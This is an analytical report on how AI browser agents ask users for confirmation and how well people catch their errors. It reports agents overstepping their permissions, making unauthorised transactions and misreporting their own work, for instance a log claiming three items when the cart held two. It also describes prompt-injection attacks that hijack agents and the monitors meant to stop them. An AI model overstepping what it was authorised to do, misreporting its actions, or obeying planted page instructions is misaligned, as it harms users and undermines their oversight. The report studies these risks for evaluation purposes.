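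| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from red-teamers | Fable 5 | Not given | 0.3% |

None of these figures measures the user's contribution. For the tests after the 2025 pilot, Anthropic describes the attackers, the models and the automatic safeguards, but does not mention anyone approving actions. The numbers in the table would be the same whether Claude customers caught every bad request or approved everything.

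The figures also don't show whether manual approval is safer than automatic approval. Anthropic suggests considering manual approval for work with real consequences, such as handling money or sending messages in the user's name. Yet it describes the software that screens each action as part of the automatic mode, and the best results in the table include that software. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the company's system card for Opus 5 also reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with the automatic mode on, but 3.7% did without it. A customer who switches to manual approval may therefore be replacing a check that Anthropic has measured with her own review, which it hasn't measured.

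### Willison's objection to 11.2%

Willison (2025), the developer who later tried watch mode in Atlas, responded to the pilot in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* on the day Anthropic announced it. He credited the company for spending most of its announcement on the risks and called its approach the most open-eyed he had seen. But he also called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining how releasing such an agent could be a good idea without protection that works every time.

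The number is a success rate per attack, and most pages contain no attack, so it doesn't mean that one shopping trip in nine goes wrong. Willison's concern makes more sense from the attacker's side, because someone who plants text on a popular page can reach many agents with no extra effort. If 1,000 agents read an attack of average strength from Anthropic's test, about 112 would act on it.

Judging by its later results, Anthropic has answered much of the objection in a year. Fable 5's attack success rate is 0.3%, so the same page would hijack three agents in 1,000. Anthropic also found by manual review that all the successful attacks were in low-severity scenarios.

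Anthropic changed the test between the 11.2% and 0.3% results, however, so the two rates are not directly comparable. In the November 2025 test, 1.4% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded with that month's safeguards. In the later, harder test, 16.7% succeeded, even with the strongest safeguards available by then. Anthropic had also changed the model's settings and the way it graded results, so the new attacks may not account for the whole difference. Because the later test is harder, the newer models' results are more impressive than a direct comparison suggests. However, a rate near zero applies only to the kinds of attacks included in the test.

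Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 57.1% of cases even with safeguards on. That test did not use the Chrome extension, and newer models do better, but a real attacker can also try again. Anthropic calls prompt injection a moving target and has released newer models since August. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews their system card, which has a section on prompt injection in agents.

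The later figures don't address the second part of Willison's objection. He noted that Anthropic did not recommend autonomous mode and that the default setting required much more of the user, but this didn't reassure him because it left security decisions to end users. He later made the same complaint about Atlas. Better software reduces the number of dangerous decisions users face, but it doesn't make them better at the remaining ones. The remaining attacks may also be harder to spot than earlier ones, because they got past a strong model.

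### Google's computer-use model

Google supplies a computer-use model to developers, who build it into their own products. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) documents the October 2025 version. The Decoder reported that Google was already using that model in several products, including Project Mariner, an experimental agent that browses the web for its user.

Google trained its model to recognise high-stakes actions, such as buying something, downloading a file or sending a message, and to ask for confirmation before taking them if the developer's instructions require it. A separate safety system also monitors the model's actions and can require confirmation for payments, access to health or financial records, messages and changes to files.

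The approval can come from "a developer or user", so the person who confirms isn't necessarily the customer. Google's terms forbid developers from bypassing a required confirmation. But the developer's program displays the question and sends back the answer, so Google has to rely on that program to report the user's decision accurately.

In the sample code in Google's guide, when the safety system requires confirmation, a short function prints the explanation and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for a reply. The program then marks the action as acknowledged. The function is clearly a placeholder, with a note that the other possible answer is "TERMINATE", but a developer who didn't replace it with a real question would ship an agent that approves all its own requests. The guide's sample explanation is "Must check check-box", and a customer could not tell from it what she was agreeing to.

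Developers can also turn off some of the rules. Google sorts them into seven categories, which cover payments, sensitive records, messages, new accounts, changes to files and data, cookie and privacy prompts, and legal terms. Turning off a category only states a preference, so the system may still ask for confirmation in some cases. Two agents built on the same Google model could therefore ask their users to confirm quite different actions.

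Google's suggested instructions for developers address the risk that a page changes after the agent asks for confirmation but before it clicks. Once the user agrees, the agent should look at the screen again before continuing, which gives it a chance to notice a change such as a new price.

### Three ways Chrome decides to ask

Google can build the questions into its own browser. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025), a member of the Chrome security team, described the design a few weeks before Google launched the agent, auto browse. Parker names three occasions on which Chrome involves the user, each with a different trigger.

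The user has to confirm before Chrome's agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or personal medical information. Chrome identifies these sites using a fixed list.

Chrome also asks the user before letting Google Password Manager sign the agent in to a site. The model has no direct access to the stored passwords, so it can't use them without going through the browser.

The last occasion covers purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions. No list can identify every such action, so a model has to recognise when the next click is one. Parker is more cautious here, writing that the agent "will try to pause" and then either get the user's permission or ask her to complete the step.

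Parker calls the check against the list deterministic, meaning the same site always produces the same result. Nothing written on a web page can change that result. The list may omit a site, such as a small credit union, but anyone can discover the omission by sending the agent there, and Google can then fix it permanently. A model's judgement can't be checked site by site in this way. The model may detect the buy button in one shop and miss it in another with an unusual layout, and an attacker can design a page to mislead it. Testing gives a failure rate, and no single correction brings that rate to zero. Parker compares the model-based trigger to Google's other safety classifiers, which the company is constantly working to make more accurate on edge cases.

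The dependable checks are narrow. A list of sites can be used to detect when the agent is about to enter a bank's website, but not to distinguish reading a balance from changing a postal address. The sign-in check doesn't apply on sites where the user is already signed in, and auto browse can use any of those sites.

The runner is signed in to her email and the shop, and a shoe shop is unlikely to be on a list of banks and clinics. Of the three checks, then, only the model's judgement could keep her from getting the size 38. Chrome also has defences that don't involve her, including the User Alignment Critic, a second model that can block actions that don't serve her request.

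### What Google's agents ask for now

9to5Google (2026) reported that, at the launch in January 2026, Gemini required users to press the buy button themselves, and the post button if they had asked it to share something on social media. To press the buy button, the runner would have to go to the shop's checkout page, where the size should appear next to the shoes.

Google makes weaker promises on its current help page. Gemini "may ask" the user to take over to finalise a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account. It "aims to ask" for confirmation before it sends messages, changes the user's data, submits a web form, schedules an event or opens a site with highly sensitive financial or health data. Google seems to have chosen these verbs carefully, since it acknowledges on the same page that the agent might complete a purchase without permission.

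Google makes a firmer claim to companies that buy Chrome for their employees. In *Future Mode Part 2*, a post on a Google blog for business customers, Google product director Berschadski (2026) writes that auto browse intentionally stops before it finalises a contract, submits a financial transaction or sends a mass email. He writes that Chrome enforces this by requiring "explicit human approval before any high-stakes action is committed". The help page is the safer guide to what a consumer can expect because, like Parker's description of the design, it acknowledges that the model can make mistakes.

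Google later added the plan that the user reviews before a task starts. An earlier version of its help page described the agent starting work as soon as she submitted her request. Google warns that Gemini chooses the websites and may share her personal information with them, so approving the plan gives her less control over where her data goes than the list of sites in Claude's older panel.

Gemini Spark, a newer Google agent, can use auto browse for longer jobs. The first time it needs to use the web on a given computer, it asks for permission to connect to Chrome, and after that it asks before every task that involves browsing. Spark can work in the user's own browser or in a remote one, where the task continues even if she closes her device. When a website in the remote browser requires a sign-in, Spark stops and waits for her to take over.

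Google explains that clicking Stop in Chrome's side panel ends Spark's browsing there but doesn't cancel the task. Gemini then tries to work out how to continue, and may switch to the remote browser or another tool. To cancel the task, the user has to click a different Stop button, in Spark's text box. A user who sees the agent doing something alarming and clicks the nearest Stop button could believe she has ended the task while it continues elsewhere.

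### How often the agents ask

OpenAI published a figure for how often the first Operator failed to ask for confirmation when it should have. No such figure appears in Google's model card, Parker's account of Chrome's design, the auto browse help page, or Anthropic's announcements and help pages for Claude in Chrome. Google's model card does report how well the model completes tasks, including 69.0% on a benchmark of everyday web tasks, but a model could score well on that benchmark without ever asking the user anything.

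Google tests its Chrome agent against malicious sites generated by automated systems. Parker writes that the attacks' success rates give engineers immediate feedback on every change, but he doesn't publish the rates. Google also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach. Google said it had specially trained Gemini 3.5 Flash, a later model with computer use built in, against prompt injection. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* points out that Google published no research or test results to support this claim.

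Someone choosing between the products can therefore compare what each company intends the user to do, but not how reliably the agents let the user do it. The OpenAI entries below combine several products because no single product has all the controls.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic (Claude in Chrome) | Google (auto browse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | User approves each ChatGPT Wallet purchase with a face or fingerprint check | Prohibited, so the user places the order | May ask the user to take over and finish |
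| Messages | Agent is designed to ask before it sends an email | Asks in manual mode; no specific rule for sending in the other modes | Aims to ask before sending |
| Passwords | User enters them in a takeover | 1Password can fill them in without showing Claude | Google Password Manager fills them in, with the user's permission |
| Financial sites | ChatGPT agent, now withdrawn, required supervision in bank accounts and was meant to refuse transfers | Asks before opening one; transactions prohibited | Asks before opening a site on a fixed list |
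| Standing permission | User can allow a site, and dot owners can set Custom Rules | User can always allow a site, except for downloads, sensitive data, authorisations and permanent deletions | User can let Gemini sign in to a site until she withdraws permission |

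## Checking whether the agent asks when it should

Before releasing Operator, OpenAI measured how many mistakes the model made and how often it stopped to ask. In the trial without safeguards, which used 100 typical requests such as making purchases and managing email, the model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were hard to undo or possibly severe:

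- It sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- On two occasions, it wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for food delivery.

Five serious errors in only 100 requests would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The model also dates from January 2025, and newer ones presumably do better. The count is still useful because OpenAI published an estimate of how much of this risk confirmations remove, and readers can check what users would have to do for that estimate to hold.

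### How often the agents ask

OpenAI measured Operator's confirmation recall on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. If every task counted equally, it went ahead without asking in about 49 of them. OpenAI did not publish results for each category, so Operator may have done much worse in some than in others. For example, if it had asked 97% of the time in 19 categories and never in the twentieth, its average would still have been 92%.

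OpenAI reported that the o3 version of Operator scored 94% on the same test and asked before every financial transaction in it. For ChatGPT agent, it reported an overall recall of 91.0%, with 100% for both payments and changes to permissions (such as who can open a shared document) and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. Nearly all the misses were therefore in less critical actions.

ChatGPT agent wasn't necessarily worse at asking than the o3 Operator. In the same table, OpenAI lists the two Operator models at 90.8% and 92.1%, both lower than in their own reports, so it had probably changed the test or the scoring. OpenAI also calls ChatGPT agent's 91.0% an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were false negatives, which seems to mean that the agent had asked and the scoring missed it.

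OpenAI used much smaller tests for the accidental sharing of private data. ChatGPT agent passed all eight tasks that staff checked by hand, but an agent that failed one time in ten would still pass all eight about 43% of the time.

In March 2026 OpenAI changed how its models learn when to ask for confirmation, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Earlier models learned a single confirmation policy during training. GPT-5.4 learned to follow a policy in its written instructions, so OpenAI can fix a gap in the policy by editing the text, and developers can write stricter or looser policies for their own products. OpenAI introduced a new version of the recall test at the same time, so the 2025 and 2026 figures are hard to compare.

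OpenAI has continued to publish recall figures under the new system. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes those for GPT-5.4 and its successor, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes the July figures.

| Model | Released | Payments | High-stakes messages | Overall (2025) or general (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | Not given | Not given | 92% |
| Operator (o3) | May 2025 | 100% | Not given | 94% |
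| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 100% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 98% | 99% | 93% |

The models ask most reliably before payments, although GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model of its family, scored 98%, slightly below its predecessors. At that rate, an agent that made 1,000 purchases like those in the test would place about 20 of them without asking. The drop may be due to chance, since OpenAI doesn't give the number of test tasks, and the smallest model in the family scored 100%. The general confirmation rate has stayed at 93% or 94% for OpenAI's main models.

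OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the report on an August update to the chat models, has no section on confirmations, probably because the agent ChatGPT Work stayed on the July models. In September OpenAI published a different kind of test, which measured what the agents did wrong with and without a confirmation policy.

An agent could score 100% on recall by asking before every click. OpenAI's recall tables for computer use don't show how many of an agent's questions were unnecessary, although OpenAI tracks "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and classes it as a deceptive behaviour.

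Recall also depends on the policy behind the test. If the policy doesn't require confirmation before removing a label from an email, an agent that never asks about labels loses no points. A perfect score would mean that the agent asked every time OpenAI's policy required it.

### From asking to preventing

Asking prevents nothing unless the user then stops the mistake. Let r be confirmation recall and c the catch rate. If an agent is about to take N wrong actions, it asks about r × N of them, and the user stops a share c of those. Therefore:

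share of errors prevented = r × c

Of the five conditions for a working confirmation, r covers the first and c covers the next three. The formula assumes the fifth, which is that a refusal stops the action.

With r = 0.92, users would have to stop about 98% of the wrong actions they were shown (c = 0.90 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.98) to achieve the 90% reduction in risk that OpenAI reported for Operator.

If users instead stop half of them, the reduction is 0.92 × 0.5, or 46%. Five serious errors per 100 tasks would then fall to 2.7, compared with 0.5 under OpenAI's figure.

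| Share of displayed errors the user stops (c) | Serious errors left per 100 tasks when r = 0.92 | Serious errors left per 100 tasks when r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 98% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 4.1 | 4.0 |

The last column describes an agent that never fails to ask. With r = 1, the share of serious errors prevented equals c, the user's catch rate. If that rate is 50%, raising recall from 92% to 100% would lower the number of serious errors only from 2.7 to 2.5 per 100 tasks. Raising the catch rate to 60% while keeping recall at 92% would lower it further, to about 2.2. A 90% reduction needs a catch rate of at least 90%, even with perfect recall. OpenAI's recall was already high in January 2025, so most of the uncertainty about its claim lies in c, which can be measured only in experiments with people.

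OpenAI doesn't explain how it arrived at 90%. It may have assumed that every confirmation prevents the mistake, in which case the reduction would be about the same as the 92% recall. This explanation seems quite likely, but it's a guess. If it's right, the 90% applies to a user who never approves a mistake. OpenAI may instead have counted all 13 original errors, since stopping 12 of them would be a 92% reduction, which is close to 90%. Or it may have weighted the errors by severity, since it writes of reducing "risk" and not the number of mistakes. The figure can't be a simple count of the five serious errors, because stopping four of them would be an 80% reduction and stopping all five would be 100%.

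The true reduction could be higher than r × c, because an agent that has to write down whom an email is for, or what is in the cart, might notice its own mistake and correct it before the user sees the question. Confirmation would then have prevented an error without the user having to catch it. OpenAI doesn't report how often this happens, so the formula can't include it.

### Which of the five errors a user could see

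A single catch rate also treats all mistakes as equally visible, which OpenAI's five serious errors clearly weren't.

A mistake in the food order is probably the easiest to catch. The customer knows what she wanted to eat, so she can spot the wrong dish if the request names it. If the request gives only the restaurant and the total, she'd have to open the cart to check.

The misaddressed email is nearly as easy to catch, provided that the confirmation request shows the full address. If it shows only a first name, a user who knows two people called Anna couldn't tell which one would receive the email.

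A confirmation for the medication reminder could show the wrong date and the user might still approve it, because a reminder for 14 March looks just as sensible as one for 13 March. A user who dictated the date herself may notice the mistake. But if she told the agent to take the date from a doctor's email, she, like the runner with her shoe size, would have to go back to the source to check. She might not do that for something as small as a reminder, even though a missed dose could be worse than anything else on the list.

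The removed labels are the hardest case. The agent might not ask at all, because taking a label off an email doesn't send, buy or delete anything. If it did ask, the user would need to see which emails it had selected, or at least how many. Operator's sample request for deleting emails showed neither in the chat. She might agree to remove a label from what she thought were a few emails, and later find that it had been on several hundred and she could no longer tell which.

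Suppose the agent asks about all five, and the user stops the wrong dish and the wrong recipient but approves the reminder and both label changes. The agent would have perfect recall, but confirmations would have prevented two of the five errors, or 40%.

### Whether the agent asks about its own mistakes

The r × c calculation takes r from a test of whether the agent asks before risky actions in general, but r should be the recall for mistaken actions specifically. That recall could be lower, because the same misunderstanding can cause both the mistake and the failure to ask. For example, an agent that mistakes a "Buy now" button for "Add to cart" would click it without asking for confirmation. Recall for mistaken actions could also be higher, if the model tends to ask when it is unsure.

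The September test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some evidence on whether agents ask when they should. It measured how often OpenAI's models caused unintended outcomes in realistic workplace software, including email, messaging and web browsing. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately confusing, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. It ran the models once without a confirmation policy and once with the default user policy. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which powers dots, were as follows.

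| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

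The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about 80%. OpenAI's description of the test doesn't mention anyone answering the agent's questions, so the test probably counted a pause for approval as a safe outcome. If so, the 80% is a rough measure of r for transactions that would otherwise have gone wrong. That is well below Sol's 98% recall for payments in July. The two tests differ in other ways, and OpenAI made the September one hard on purpose, so the gap would probably be smaller in everyday use. Still, it suggests that recall drops when the agent is confused about what the user has authorised. With r = 0.8 and users who stop half the errors they are asked to confirm, confirmations would prevent 40% of all errors.

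The policy helped Sol less with other kinds of error, perhaps because they are harder to recognise than a purchase. It cut unauthorised messages by about a third and leaks of private data by slightly more.

Astra benefited much less from the policy than Sol did. Its unauthorised transactions fell by just over a third, and its data leaks didn't fall at all. Astra made so few errors that it did better without a confirmation policy than Sol did with one. Much of Astra's safety advantage over Sol therefore came from better judgement rather than from asking the user more questions. The remaining errors may also be the ones that confirmation is least likely to prevent, because Astra doesn't identify those actions as needing approval.

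In longer jobs, a dot may work through a series of requests, and permission given for one doesn't always extend to the next. Recall tests built from single tasks would miss this difficulty. OpenAI tested it by giving dots a first task, then five or ten related ones, and then a final task, often changing what the dot was allowed to do without telling it directly. The dot had to work out the limits from records, earlier decisions and its confirmation policy. It overstepped moderately in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI found no severe breaches, and its examples of moderate ones, such as editing a shared document, might not bother a user much. But the rate roughly doubled when the number of tasks in between doubled, and an always-on agent may handle far more than ten.

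Dots did better when OpenAI explicitly changed a user's permission partway through a task, adapting correctly in all 17 cases. Testers who tried to trick them found weaknesses in how they asked for confirmation, and OpenAI rewrote the policy in response. In the scenarios OpenAI retested, dots followed the new policy even when the user had told them never to ask permission.

### When most warnings are false

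Operator's prompt injection monitor rarely missed an attack, but many of its warnings to the user would have been false alarms.

OpenAI tested the monitor on 77 prompt injection attempts from its red-teaming sessions. The monitor caught 99% of them, missing one borderline case that didn't work on Operator anyway. On 13,704 screens from normal use, it raised 46 false alarms, or about one per 300.

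Both figures sound good. But the share of warnings that are real also depends on how common attacks are, and OpenAI didn't publish a figure for that. Let b be the share of screens that contain an attack, s the share of attacks that the monitor flags, and f the share of ordinary screens that it flags by mistake. Then:

share of warnings that are real = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, a rate chosen only for illustration, then 100 out of a million screens would contain one. The monitor would flag 99 of those, along with about 3,360 of the 999,900 ordinary screens. Only about 3% of its roughly 3,460 warnings would be real.

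The share of warnings that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are. If one screen in 1,000 contained an attack, about 23% of warnings would be real, compared with about 0.3% at one in 100,000. Half the warnings would be real only if roughly one screen in 300 contained an attack, which seems very high for someone booking restaurants and buying shoes.

OpenAI also reports that the monitor had 90% precision on its test set, meaning that nine out of ten flags were correct. With 76 attacks caught, that implies about eight false alarms, so the test set must have contained some harmless examples. The 90% is compatible with the 3% because attacks were far more common in the test set than they are likely to be on the web. A customer who expected nine out of ten warnings to be real would therefore be badly misled.

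Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of warnings that are real. During one red-teaming session, OpenAI updated the monitor in response to new discoveries, raising its recall from 79% to 99% in a day. This improvement matters a great deal to users who encounter one of those attacks. But if one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, it would raise the share of real warnings only from 2.3% to 2.9%. Also cutting false alarms to a tenth of their measured rate would raise the share to about 23%.

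If a typical task took 30 screens, a user would see a false alarm about every ten tasks, which might not feel like many, and a warning of a real attack about every 330. If she always let Operator resume after a warning, she would be right about 97% of the time, but every attack the monitor had caught would reach the model. The model would resist many of them. In OpenAI's tests, the finished Operator followed the injected instructions in 23% of 31 scenarios, compared with 62% without mitigations. So fewer than 3% of warnings would concern an attack that was going to work, and after a long run of false alarms she might stop reading the warnings.

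Ordinary confirmations have a similar imbalance, because most of the actions an agent asks about are correct. If each of OpenAI's 100 test requests had ended in one confirmation, and each error had occurred in a different request, the user would have been right to approve at least 87 of them. Only five of the 100 would have involved a serious error. The imbalance grows as models improve. An agent that made one serious error in 1,000 tasks would be much safer, but its user would approve 999 correct actions for every serious mistake she had a chance to stop.

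## Checking whether users notice what is wrong

OpenAI estimated that confirmations remove 90% of the risk from Operator's mistakes. To achieve that, users would have to stop nearly every wrong action the agent showed them. A few research teams have tested how well people do this, mostly with small groups and staged tasks. In the experiments that most resemble a confirmation, people caught roughly half of what was wrong.

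### Overseeing Operator on manipulative pages

One of these experiments used Operator itself. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how agents and people cope with dark patterns, page designs that steer visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. A shop might pre-tick a box that shares the customer's data, or word a consent question so confusingly that she agrees by accident. The researchers built 16 websites modelled on popular shopping, social media and video services. Each site had one dark pattern and an ordinary task, such as buying a product or posting a comment.

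They first ran six agents on the sites with nobody watching. Operator was the only one that never simply fell for a manipulation. It avoided 11 and stopped at the other five to ask the user. The agents often avoided a manipulation without any sign of having recognised it, so some of their success was luck. One ignored a page's emotional language only because it picked the first item with a reasonable price.

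Each of 22 people then did eight of the tasks alone and oversaw Operator on the other eight. They used invented personal details, and the researchers didn't tell them the study was about manipulation. Overseeing meant watching a recording of Operator at work, with its written account of the steps beside a picture of the browser. Participants could pause the video. The researchers counted letting it play on as approval and skipping ahead as an objection.

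Averaged over the 16 sites, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% when they oversaw Operator. They did better as overseers on ten sites and worse on two, and the two conditions tied at 100% on the other four. The paper reports an improvement on 14 sites, which must include the ties.

The average overstates how much the overseers contributed, because on 11 of the sites Operator had avoided the manipulation by itself in the earlier test. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, the overseers only had to let it continue. The five sites where Operator had stopped to ask are a better test of how much the user helps.

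| What the page did | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Selected a harmful setting in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Asked a confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pushed the user to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Made optional registration look compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised relevant information | 20% | 33% |
| Average | 33% | 54% |

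Oversight clearly helped on the first two sites, and a person with a cautious agent did better on average than a person alone. But on the pages where Operator had left the decision to the user, overseers still let the manipulation through nearly half the time. Each figure is based on only about 11 people, so one or two of them could account for the drop on the registration site.

Because the study used recordings, it is hard to say whether live users would do better or worse. Participants who did nothing approved the next step by default, whereas an agent that asks for confirmation waits for an answer. This probably lowered the catch rate. But refusing was also easier than it would be in real life, because participants lost nothing by skipping a task, while a user who refuses an order goes without the item.

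### What the overseers looked at

Overseeing an agent changed where people looked. Most participants moved back and forth between the written steps and the browser, and some read only the steps. Eight said they missed actions while switching because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why Operator did what it did, and one guessed that it had picked a product because it was the cheapest. Working out the agent's reasons left participants with less attention for the page.

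People also tended to look only where the agent had been. Four participants admitted paying attention only to the item Operator selected, and two inspected only the tab it had opened. One participant accepted its choice of bin bags, but later went back to the site and realised the bags might be a smaller size. The runner could approve the size 38 in the same way, because she sees only the order and not the alternatives.

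This may be why people overseeing an agent noticed fewer dark patterns even though they avoided more of them. When asked after each task whether they had noticed one, they said no 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they had worked alone. Tang and colleagues attribute the higher avoidance to caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as moving past the terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Lay users can do this too, because they don't need to understand the dark pattern to stop the task.

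This kind of caution works only if the agent does something that looks odd, and choosing the wrong shoe size takes the same click as choosing the right one. When Operator directly asked participants to confirm an action, such as placing an order, they almost always examined it and then confirmed it.

The study has other limits. The participants came through social media and word of mouth, and all but one had a university degree. Each site contained a single dark pattern, whereas real shops often combine several.

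### People and agents miss the same tricks

User confirmation is most useful when the user notices what the agent missed. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) compared people and agents on 55 real websites, including Amazon, IKEA and Starbucks. A browser extension inserted dark patterns into the pages as they loaded. The 29 participants believed they were in a simulated shopping study, and 25 of them thought the dark patterns were the websites' own.

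The participants avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns, and the five agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. The researchers found no reliable overall difference between the two groups. The results show how well people can spot these tricks on a page in front of them, but they don't give a catch rate, because the participants were shopping for themselves and not overseeing an agent.

People and agents also did well and badly on the same types of trick. Both almost always resisted fake social proof, such as invented reviews, and buttons that tried to shame them into accepting an offer. Both did badly on tricks that are easy to overlook. People avoided preselected options 44% of the time, confusing wording 47% and hidden information 18%. The test for hidden information was demanding, because a shopper failed if she never clicked on a line that revealed, for example, an extra fee. Still, all three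 rates are close to those Tang and colleagues found on their own sites for people working alone.

Some participants said they dismissed pop-ups and pre-ticked boxes by reflex and barely read them. Dismissing a pop-up closes it, but a pre-ticked box stays ticked unless the user unticks it.

Shared weaknesses make a human check less valuable than the separate scores suggest. With all nine types of dark pattern weighted equally, the highest-scoring agent, which ran on GPT-5, missed 29%, and people in the study missed 31%. If an overseer were as good at spotting each type as the average shopper in the study, and the overseer's weaknesses were unrelated to the agent's, both would miss about 9%. Multiplying their miss rates for each type and then averaging the results gives about 17%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that their misses are independent within each type, but it suggests that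 overlapping weaknesses could almost double the number of tricks that get past both.

In the agent tests, OpenAI's agent often stopped to ask for permission, which would have ended the run. Guo and colleagues therefore had another model answer for the user, and it approved every permission request, so the agent's 63.7% is its score with a user who approves everything. The researchers didn't repeat the test with real people answering, which would have shown how much their answers added.

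The participants had a median age of 25, were well educated and shopped online at least once a week. Earlier studies that the paper cites found older and less educated people more susceptible to dark patterns, so an average customer might do worse.

### Showing the agent's work differently

If people miss errors because they look in the wrong place, a better display might help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). They used Magentic-UI, an experimental computer-use agent from Microsoft that lets users edit its plan, take over the browser and approve consequential actions. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were already familiar with such agents.

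In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once with the existing display, which lists every step the agent takes. They failed only once in nine attempts to add a pizza to a cart. In that case, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items, and the participant believed it, although the cart contained only two.

They did much worse when the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants involved noticed. None of the three got the right answer.

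The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished job: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of what the task required, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. People recognised a wrong answer 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

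People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable, which helps explain the flowchart's poor result. A flowchart of the runner's order would show the agent opening the receipt, finding the shoe and choosing a size. Every step would make sense, but the flowchart would not show the misread 39.

For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full log and highlighted the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the new display and four with the old one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could check the answers on the web and had about five minutes for each.

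| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display made people faster and more confident, but it didn't help them catch more errors. The paper doesn't give a separate catch rate, but its figures imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers, or 54%, with each display. Accuracy rose only because people wrongly rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new one.

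The researchers suspect that the green ticks on the checklist made people too confident. A requirement got a tick whenever the agent reported that it was met, even if the agent was wrong. Operator's confirmation requests had the same weakness, because they also relied on the agent's own account.

With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. The tasks were also harder than checking a shoe order, because the researchers favoured questions that no single screenshot could settle. In other respects the participants' job was easier. The researchers asked them directly whether each answer was correct and gave them several minutes to decide, presumably far longer than most people spend on a confirmation.

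### Feeling sure and being right

Users who know they might be missing something can slow down or ask for help. However, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) found that people's confidence was little help in recognizing when they might be missing something.

The researchers began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without much checking. Some did this on purpose when little was at stake, while others realised only afterwards that they had done it. One had stopped paying close attention until the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

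In the main experiment, 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python did six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which the check didn't reveal. The instructions warned participants that passing the check didn't guarantee correct code.

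Participants readily spotted the faults that the check had exposed. They fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They also rated their checking as more thorough when they fixed it. Asking users how carefully they checked may therefore be more useful than asking whether they are sure.

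The defects also differed greatly in how easy they were to find. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another. A single catch rate would not describe all of these defects accurately, just as it would not for Operator's five serious errors.

Feedback seems to have helped. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice may explain part of the gain. They didn't check more often, but they chose better what to check. Consumers rarely get such prompt feedback. The runner will find out about the size 38 when the box arrives, but someone whose agent has removed a label from an old email may never find out.

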